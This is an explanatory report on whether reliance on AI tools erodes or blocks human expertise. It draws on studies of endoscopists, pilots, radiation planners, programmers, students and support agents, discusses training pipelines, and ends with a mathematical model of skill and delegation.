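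Another figure in the paper adds to this doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, still below the 28.4% they found without it before it was introduced. Perhaps the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favor the explanation that the doctors' own detection fell and the AI made up only part of the loss. If they are right, trials that compare AI-assisted with unaided examinations by the same doctors exaggerate the benefit of AI. Here, the software would appear to raise detection by 2.9 points (25.3 − 22.4), although detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before its introduction.

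*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection to the study, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks, because both results are compatible with a loss of skill. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, almost exactly what one would expect if doctors found adenomas in fewer patients but as many as before in each of those patients. This measure varies more between patients, so the same fall is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), but they are so rare that the study couldn't rule out a drop of nearly half.

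The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues say that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections, and the men's decline could be chance.

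Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors had also kept practising. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, about a fifth fewer than in the first, and that count leaves out the early procedures at each centre. Lack of practice can hardly explain a large loss under those conditions, but a change in habits could. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when software was marking growths for them.

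In a published letter on the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. Replying to this letter and two others, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

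### Results from Norway and Japan

A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed in June 2026. In it, 13 Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them ended lower than they had started and three ended higher. Neither these six nor their seven less experienced colleagues changed significantly from before to after.

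Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any deskilling may therefore wear off once the tool is gone, as a lapse of attention would.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, as well as a rise to about 31%. AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mostly small ones, since their detection of advanced adenomas held up.

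Taishi Okumura's team followed one hospital in Japan for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and that it continued to improve among doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53. However, the doctors' three further years of experience could have hidden a small loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the software. It also wrongly describes the Polish decline as worst among less experienced doctors, since all of the doctors in that study were highly experienced.

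| Study | Experienced doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19 | On AI-free days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 6 | After giving up AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (polyps of 5 mm or more) |
| *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Japan | 53, of varying skill | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

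*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its label for results from a single study or from designs that leave room for other explanations. That is a fair rating. The three studies together give some reason to expect doctors to be less watchful when a familiar tool is off, but they offer little evidence that a few months of using AI destroys decades of skill.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

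Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. With the autopilot off, the pilots steered by hand, but a computer still showed them where to point the aircraft. When the researchers turned off that guidance too, the pilots had to work from the basic instruments. The researchers counted significant departures from the correct speed, altitude or course.

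The pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental side of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, a problem that *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) also highlights. They also struggled to work out the next navigational step and to recognise failed instruments. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may therefore keep some of the skill without touching the controls.

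The study has no scores from the same pilots earlier in their careers and no comparison group that flew without automation, so some of the pilots may never have been good at the tasks they failed. Hand-flying skill may also be less durable than the results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in simulators and found that those with little recent practice flew less precisely by hand.

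The crash of Air France flight 447, which writers on automation often cite, is at best a mixed example of skill loss. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty airspeed readings led the autopilot to disconnect. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the crash as a case of degraded skill, but the passage it quotes from the accident report attributes the crash to the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude, which is different from losing a skill the crew once had.

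Regulators have nonetheless concluded that pilots need to practise. *An Intelligent Evaluation Algorithm for Pilot Flight Training Ability* describes a 2013 safety alert in which the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to improve their pilots' manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* summarises the agency's later guidance that pilots should keep up their manual skills, stay mentally involved while the automation flies, and keep checking that its output is reasonable. The airlines' trade association, IATA, warns that continuous use of automation can make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous state.

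### Radiation planning: good output, fading skill

A fall in skill can go unnoticed because employers usually measure what a person and a tool produce together. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed a North American hospital system for a year after it introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The software proposes how to distribute the dose to destroy a tumour and spare healthy tissue. Doctors, physicists and dosimetrists (the specialists who draw up the plans) then review and adjust the proposal. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops and watched 52 working sessions, with 42 participants in all, eight of them administrators.

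The hospital found that planning was 15% faster with the software and that the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting" because he less often had an immediate sense that something in a plan was off. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

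A manager might see nothing wrong when a planner's skill fades, because serious errors can remain rare. In a hypothetical department that makes 500 plans a year, the software puts a serious flaw in 2% of them, or ten. A planner who catches nine lets one through. If her skill fades and she catches only six, four get through. The department now has four times as many serious errors, but 496 of its 500 plans are still sound and all of them are finished sooner. The expected number of serious errors per quarter rises only from 0.25 to 1.

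Ehsan and colleagues call the loss of skill demonstrable, but their evidence for it is mostly self-reports. The one direct check was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists completed a plan without AI, but took longer than they used to. The researchers report no timings from before the software arrived, and anyone might be slower in a workshop with colleagues watching. The change in working habits is better supported, because the researchers saw some of it happen. Making fewer candidate plans also means less practice, which is a plausible first step towards losing the skill.

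Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a clearer case of lasting loss, from before generative AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants had gone years without practice, while the Polish doctors kept doing unaided examinations every week.

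### Which skills fade fastest, and how they return

Psychologists use the term "skill decay" for the loss of a skill through disuse. The standard review, by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), combined results from dozens of experiments. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put the average person below roughly 92% of earlier scores. As with Casner's pilots, performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. It also fell more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed.

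Most of these experiments tested people who had only recently learned a task, so experienced workers should lose less. One reason is overlearning. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) defines this as practising a skill beyond the point of first mastering it. A lawyer who has drafted 2,000 contracts has much more practice to draw on than one who has drafted 20. She may still forget knowledge she rarely used, such as the rules for an unusual type of lease, and an AI system is also more likely to need correcting in those cases.

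Skills generally return faster than people first acquired them. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s, measured the difference as savings:

(*T*₁ − *T*₂)/*T*₁

Here *T*₁ is the time the first learning took and *T*₂ the time needed to relearn. If a bookkeeper took 40 hours to learn a tax procedure and needs 10 to relearn it, her savings are 75%. Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, and his savings were about a third after one day and a fifth after a month. He forgot quickly at first and then much more slowly. Professional knowledge is more coherent than random syllables and should last longer, but there is little evidence on how long people who have relied on AI take to recover a skill.

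Fast relearning helps only when there is time for it. If an accounting system fails, the firm can give its staff a week with the manual and some old files, but a crew whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately. Loss of skill is therefore more dangerous in jobs where a person must take over without warning, and employers have the most reason to prevent it there.

### Surveys of worried workers

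Scientific American cites a 2026 survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't measure how many have actually lost skills, because a nurse may worry about a skill she still has or fail to notice that she has lost one.

Surveys that ask about behaviour have a similar limit. Varanasi and colleagues surveyed 403 professional writers and found that those who saw AI as a rival reported doing more to maintain their skills. Those who saw it mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but the researchers say these gains came with long-term skill deterioration. However, they surveyed the writers only once and didn't test their writing. They chose to ask about skill maintenance partly because people may not notice their own decline, which is also a good reason to distrust self-reports of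 skill. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews such research and likewise concludes that comparing heavy and light users at one moment doesn't establish that anyone's skill has declined.

### Practice without the tool

The obvious remedy is to bring back some of the practice that the tool displaced. A few of the radiation specialists did this on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another outlined tumours and organs by hand once a week and recorded the session as quality assurance. A physicist had colleagues predict the software's output before they ran it, with a free coffee for whoever came closest. This game takes little time and exercises judgement, which seems to fade sooner than manual control.

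Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation, and to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Nobody knows how much practice would be enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that such practice would be enough on its own. Its doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused that fall, unaided work was not enough to keep them watchful, and they may also have needed feedback on what they missed.

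Doing a tenth of similar tasks by hand gives up a tenth of the time a tool saves. For example, if a planner makes ten plans a week and software cuts each from 4 hours to 3.4, she saves 6 hours, and making one plan by hand reduces that by 36 minutes. This is a small loss of time for protecting her skills, if the practice works, but managers may resist it. When colleagues asked one hospital administrator for manual practice time, the administrator replied that it would be hard to sell when they were 15% faster.

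The harm to patients or customers can matter more. If AI raises detection by three percentage points, about three of every 100 patients a doctor examines without it for practice will leave with an adenoma that the AI would have helped to find. Doctors can avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, or by searching each stretch of bowel themselves before switching the AI on for a second look. Both methods also let them see what they missed.

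A hospital group could find out whether practice preserves planners' skill by asking a randomly chosen half of them to make one plan a week by hand. It would test all the planners without AI at the start and again after a year, on cases of equal difficulty, and graders would score the plans without knowing who made them. Repeating the test a few weeks later, after some retraining, would show how quickly the other half catches up.

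## Skills that beginners do not acquire

A beginner who has an AI system do the work may never acquire the skill that the work would have taught. Researchers in medical education call this never-skilling, to distinguish it from deskilling, and use the term mis-skilling for when a beginner learns a system's errors and repeats them unaided. In experiments, people who got answers from AI generally did worse than others once the researchers took it away. Those who asked for hints or explanations often did about as well as people who had worked alone. Customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI tool broke down. Generative AI is too new for anyone to have followed beginners who trained with it until they became experts, so predictions of a shortage of experts depend on several uncertain premises.

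### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives an example of never-skilling. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has to think of the many possible causes. In a study of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. If AI always writes the first list of causes, a trainee may become good at editing lists but remain unable to produce one herself.

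*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines mis-skilling as the reinforcement of incorrect behaviour by an AI system's errors or bias. For example, a trainee bookkeeper whose software files every laptop under office supplies may do the same by hand a year later and feel sure she is right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

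There is little direct evidence of either problem in medicine. *AI as Teammate* finds none yet for never-skilling. For mis-skilling, it cites a trial by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also no longer matched whether they were right. But this is mis-skilling only if the students make the same errors in later cases without the explanations, and otherwise it is automation bias.

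Both problems are harder to detect than deskilling because a beginner has no earlier performance to compare with, whereas the Polish endoscopists had a detection rate from before the software arrived. Two trainee tax advisers who use AI might both submit returns that are 97% correct, even if one would get 85% right alone and the other 50%. Their employer could find this difference by testing them without AI, but the test wouldn't show the reason for it. The trainee who scored 50% may have been a weak recruit, had a poor teacher, or relied on the tool instead of learning. Earlier trainees are an imperfect comparison because the firm may have hired differently then.

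Mis-skilling can also go uncorrected, because a supervisor who learned from the same tool may mark the error as correct. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, warns that students can seem fluent in tasks done with AI but lack the knowledge they need for licensing exams and independent care.

Researchers can get round the missing baseline by randomly deciding which beginners learn with AI and then testing everyone without it.

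### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. Their main finding is unwelcome for a company that sells coding tools, so commercial bias is less of a worry.

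Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chatbot that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz tested their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read code and find errors in it.

The AI group scored about 50% on average, and the group without AI about 65%. The published difference of 4.15 points is 15% of the total, though the paper and Anthropic's summary both give 17%. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

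The group without AI took only about two minutes longer on average, a difference that could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people in that group ran out of time on the second program, while nobody with AI did.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
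| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven participants who asked the chatbot only about concepts scored as well as the group without AI, and took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions, and the highest-scoring group had only two people.

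The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but they weren't beginners at programming, and more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. The result concerns learning an unfamiliar tool, which experienced programmers do throughout their careers. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, though they didn't test this, because a person who uses one spends less time working out what to ask.

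### Giving up sooner

People may also learn less because they stop trying. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 US adults in total, including the fraction problems described earlier. The third tested reading comprehension. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had lost the chatbot got 76% of the three right, compared with 89% for those who never had it. They also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage in that time.

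In the second fraction experiment, people who had used the chatbot reported how they had done so. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the chatbot.

The 11-point difference between people who took hints and people who took answers could be due to chance or to existing differences between the people. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the group without one, though both had practised in much the same way. That lead must have come from one or both of these causes. All the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and would have missed many differences in ability.

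Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before. They tested people within minutes of removing the chatbot, so the effect might fade by the next day or build up over years of use. Most adults have also seen fractions before, so the experiments are better evidence about effort and practice, which learning requires, than about failure to learn something new.

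### Mathematics pupils with two kinds of chatbot

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils aged roughly 14 to 17. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, some classes practised with only textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to guide pupils without giving them the solution. All pupils then sat an exam without AI.

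Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. These are relative changes, so if the textbook group averaged 60 marks, the GPT Base group would average about 50. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

Both chatbots greatly raised practice scores, but those scores were a poor measure of learning. Although GPT Tutor avoided the harm, its large advantage in practice also disappeared in the exam. The trial therefore gives no evidence that a guided tutor teaches more than ordinary practice.

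Mis-skilling may explain part of the loss. PsyPost reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time and that pupils copied its mistakes. Some pupils may have remembered a wrong method, and others may have remembered nothing because they only copied, but the exam results don't separate the two. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions in its instructions, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as in giving hints. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, which should reduce mis-skilling but might make copying more tempting.

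Another experiment found that AI help improved learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors, or none. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with none. ChatGPT's help did no worse than the tutors'. These learners received prepared explanations rather than a chatbot they could ask to solve the next problem for them.

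### Customer-support agents during outages

The best evidence that AI can teach people at work comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats, though the agents decided what to send. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled didn't speed up and the quality of their work slipped slightly.

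New agents also became productive sooner. After two months, those who had the assistant from their first day resolved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. This doesn't prove that they learned faster, because a new agent could reach that rate by sending whatever the assistant suggested.

Software outages provided a partial test of whether agents had learned from the assistant. When it stopped working, agents still did better than they had before they first got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used the assistant longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Agents who had only copied the suggestions, without learning from them, would not have shown this pattern.

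The agents may have learned less than their performance during outages suggests. Suppose an agent resolved 2.0 problems an hour before the assistant arrived, 2.6 with it and 2.3 during an outage. She appears to have kept half her gain, but if experience alone would have brought her to 2.2 by then, only a third of the remaining improvement came from the assistant. Agents who followed suggestions closely may also have been more conscientious. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, adds that the evidence comes from a single firm and one type of work, and that outages are less convincing evidence than a long randomised test of what people retain.

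### What separates the cases

Hints appear to preserve learning better than answers do. The results for the programmers, the adults doing fractions and the pupils fit this pattern, but the programmers and adults chose how to use the AI, and the chatbot that gave the pupils hints was also more accurate. The support agents, however, received complete suggested replies and still learned from them.

Tsipursky offers effort and feedback as a possible explanation. An agent who changes a suggestion and sends it finds out within a minute whether the customer is satisfied, while a pupil who copies a solution does not find out whether she understood it until the exam. The agents followed only about 35% of suggestions on average, so they were often judging replies as well as sending them. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying effort and feedback separately.

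Time spent is a poor measure of the effort that builds skill. The programmers who kept asking the chatbot to fix their errors took the longest, 31 minutes, and got the lowest scores. Error messages gave them plenty of feedback, but they passed them to the chatbot instead of working out what the messages meant.

What the tool passes on probably matters too. The support firm's assistant had learned from the firm's own conversations, with extra weight on those of its best agents. It could therefore show newcomers what a skilled colleague might write to the customer they were helping, which they would rarely see otherwise. This would explain why the weakest agents gained most, why the best gained nothing, and why weaker agents' wording became more like that of stronger agents. The Turkish pupils already had textbooks and teachers for the standard methods, so a chatbot had less to add.

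Repetition may also have helped the support agents. An agent might handle the same billing problem a hundred times and get practice from sending a good reply each time, while the programmers met each new idea only once or twice in half an hour.

A support firm could test these explanations by randomly assigning new agents to one of two versions of the assistant. One would show its suggestion immediately, and the other would show it only after the agent had typed her own reply. The firm would switch both versions off during randomly chosen hours and compare how well the two groups did. Both groups would have had the same suggestions and customers, so if the second group did better in those hours, the likely reason would be that its agents had to attempt a reply first.

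### The training-pipeline argument

The worry about individual beginners becomes a worry about whole professions in an argument with four premises:

1. People become experts largely by doing routine work as juniors.
2. AI takes over that routine work.
3. Employers and schools don't replace the lost practice.
4. Professions will still need as many human experts in the future.

If all four premises hold, there will be too few experts later. People often leave the third and fourth unstated, but the argument depends on them as much as on the first two.

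Beginners learn skills from some routine work, but not all of it. *AI as Teammate* argues that tasks such as writing up notes, entering orders and reviewing results teach trainee doctors more than people assume, and are also the easiest to hand to AI. It adds that a trainee who has mastered discharge summaries loses nothing if AI formats them, but does lose something if AI does the clinical reasoning in them. Similarly, a law firm can probably have AI number exhibits without hindering its juniors' learning, but juniors need to read the exhibits to learn what evidence looks like.

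The third premise depends partly on money. A firm might pay a junior $60,000 a year and spend $20,000 supervising her, while her routine work is worth $70,000. Training her then costs the firm $10,000 a year, or $30,000 over three years. If she later brings in $50,000 more than her pay before she leaves, the firm gains $20,000 overall. But if AI can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year, her work is worth only that much, and three years of training cost $225,000. Even if AI let her learn everything in one year, the $75,000 cost would exceed the $50,000 return. Each firm would prefer to hire experts trained elsewhere, but other firms have the same financial reason not to train them. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analyse this exchange of routine work for training in *Training in the Age of AI*. Hospitals and governments can pay for training that firms won't, as many already do for doctors.

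The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because it depends on how good AI will be when today's juniors would have become experts. If AI can do most of the expert work by then, a shortage of experts may not matter much. If it can't, the shortage will be slow to appear and slow to fix. In a profession of 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, about 33 retire each year. If firms halve their intake today and training takes five years, the number of experts stays the same for five years and then falls by about 17 a year. After 15 years in total, the profession has lost about 167 experts, or a sixth of them. A firm that notices the problem then has to wait another five years for its first extra trainees to finish training.

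AI tools that pass on experts' practice may need a continuing supply of experts. The support assistant learned from the best agents' conversations. If those agents start accepting its suggestions instead of writing their own replies, or if new expert agents stop emerging, later versions will have less to learn from.

### Surgical trainees who mostly watched

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) tests the first and third premises in surgery. Beane spent two years observing operations and then interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees take part from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console. The senior surgeon could operate almost alone, and trainees spent much of the time watching.

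Only a minority became competent with the robot. They specialised in it early, at the expense of their general training. They also practised on simulators, studied recordings, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospital rules and professional norms discouraged much of this.

Beane's findings support the claim that practice can disappear without anyone replacing it, even in institutions whose purpose includes training. The robots let an expert work without a beginner's help, but they didn't operate by themselves, so AI had not taken over a job. A senior lawyer who drafts with AI may likewise stop needing a junior's first draft, even though the junior keeps her job and still sits in on the meeting. Some trainees found other ways to learn, which suggests that simulators and protected practice could help more of them if hospitals organised these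 openly.

### Jobs for young workers

If firms are giving juniors' work to AI, they may also hire fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) reports signs of this in US payroll records. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. This estimate accounts for changes affecting whole firms. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The Danish payroll records showed no average effect on pay or hours, but an average across all ages could hide a loss among the youngest.

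AI may not explain all of the American decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and they employ many young people in exposed occupations. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this effect, but a firm that is cutting costs for any reason may stop hiring beginners first.

Job counts are an indirect test of the pipeline argument. Beane's trainees kept their jobs but lost opportunities to practice. A profession could also hire fewer juniors and still produce as many experts, if AI helped those it hired learn faster and fewer of them left. Researchers would learn more by recording which tasks juniors do in their first years and how well they do them without AI.

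### Keeping some practice for beginners

One proposal is to delay AI use until people have learned the basics. Quinn describes a plan by Ke and colleagues in which medical students first learn to reason independently, then use AI with guidance, and finally work alongside it under supervision. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting access until trainees reach basic competence and monitoring their skills long term. *AI as Teammate* recommends deciding task by task. A student on her first day in an emergency department should work out the causes of chest pain with a human teacher, while a senior trainee who has seen hundreds of such patients can safely use AI for this task. This seems more sensible than a fixed date, since a trainee may be experienced at one task and new to another, but it takes more of a supervisor's time. Nobody has compared the two approaches in a trial.

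Restrictions are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, after stricter warnings. A junior employee with a deadline has more reason to break the rule than these paid volunteers, who had nothing to gain from a good score.

An employer may do better to have a junior accountant do a few files a week herself before she sees the AI's version. She gets practice and can compare her work with the AI's, but this gives up some of the time the tool saves, as manual practice does for experienced workers. A supervisor still has to review the differences, because otherwise the junior accountant may change correct answers to match the tool's errors.

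## Whether reliance and skill loss reinforce each other

People who hand over more work get less practice, and people with less skill have more reason to hand over work. If these two effects reinforce each other, reliance could keep growing until people can no longer supervise the system they rely on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in 1983, and several mathematical models from 2026 show how two people who start out almost alike could reach opposite outcomes. But the models assume much of what drives that result, and nobody has yet shown that it happens to people who use AI.

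### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People delegate more of a task when the tool does it better than they do.
2. A skill decays when people stop practising it.
3. People need that skill to check the tool's work and to take over when it fails.
4. Nothing from outside, such as an employer's rules, restores the lost practice.

If all four hold, reliance grows past the point where people can supervise the tool. Suppose a translator gives software her routine documents because it handles them slightly better than she does. With less practice, she gets slower and less accurate. The software now looks better than she does on harder documents, so she hands those over too. Eventually she can no longer tell when it has misread a contract.

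### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made a large part of this argument about process plants and cockpits. Because designers consider a plant's operators unreliable, they automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, which in practice means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation, since usually something out of the ordinary has gone wrong. But an operator who has only monitored the plant for years may no longer be experienced at running it.

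Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. If the computer also uses more information than a person can, and works faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

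In Bainbridge's account, skill loss does not feed back into reliance, because engineers, rather than plant operators, decided how much to automate. A plant did not become more automated when its operators lost skill. At one plant, managers even had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. A programmer using an AI agent, however, can decide every morning how much work to give it, so a loss of skill can change how much she delegates.

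### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, who also worked on the one-task model of delegation and checking, turn the loop into two equations. A person faces many similar tasks over time. Her skill is *θ*, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, and she delegates a share *p* of the tasks to an AI with skill *θ*ₐ. Her skill changes at the rate

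*θ*′ = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

- (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) is learning. It grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with how much she still has to learn.
- Δ*pθ* is decay. It grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has to lose. Δ sets how strong decay is compared with learning.
- *θ*(1 − *θ*) slows all change near 0 and 1, which keeps skill between those limits.

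The share she delegates changes at the rate

*p*′ = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

Here (1 − *θ*)² is the average loss from her own errors and (1 − *θ*ₐ)² is the loss from the AI's. The larger her loss is relative to the AI's, the more she delegates. *κ* sets how fast she adjusts, and *p*(1 − *p*) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

If *p* never changes, skill settles at one level wherever it starts:

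(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With Δ = 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54. Delegation lowers her skill but does not cause a runaway loss.

When she can adjust *p*, the model has two stable outcomes: perfect skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. For *θ*ₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the tipping state between them is a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of 1/3. In that state she is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates. Her skill also stays the same, because learning (2/3 × 1/2) equals decay (2 × 1/3 × 1/2). But if her skill falls slightly, the AI looks better, she delegates more, and she gets less of the practice that would restore her skill.

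### From skill 0.4 and delegation 0.3

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the model with a person who starts at a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. They set *κ* = 3 and Δ = 2. Solving the equations step by step gives the following path. The units of time are arbitrary. The last two columns show the same person without AI.

| Time | Skill | Share delegated | Loss on all tasks | Skill without AI | Loss without AI |
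|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

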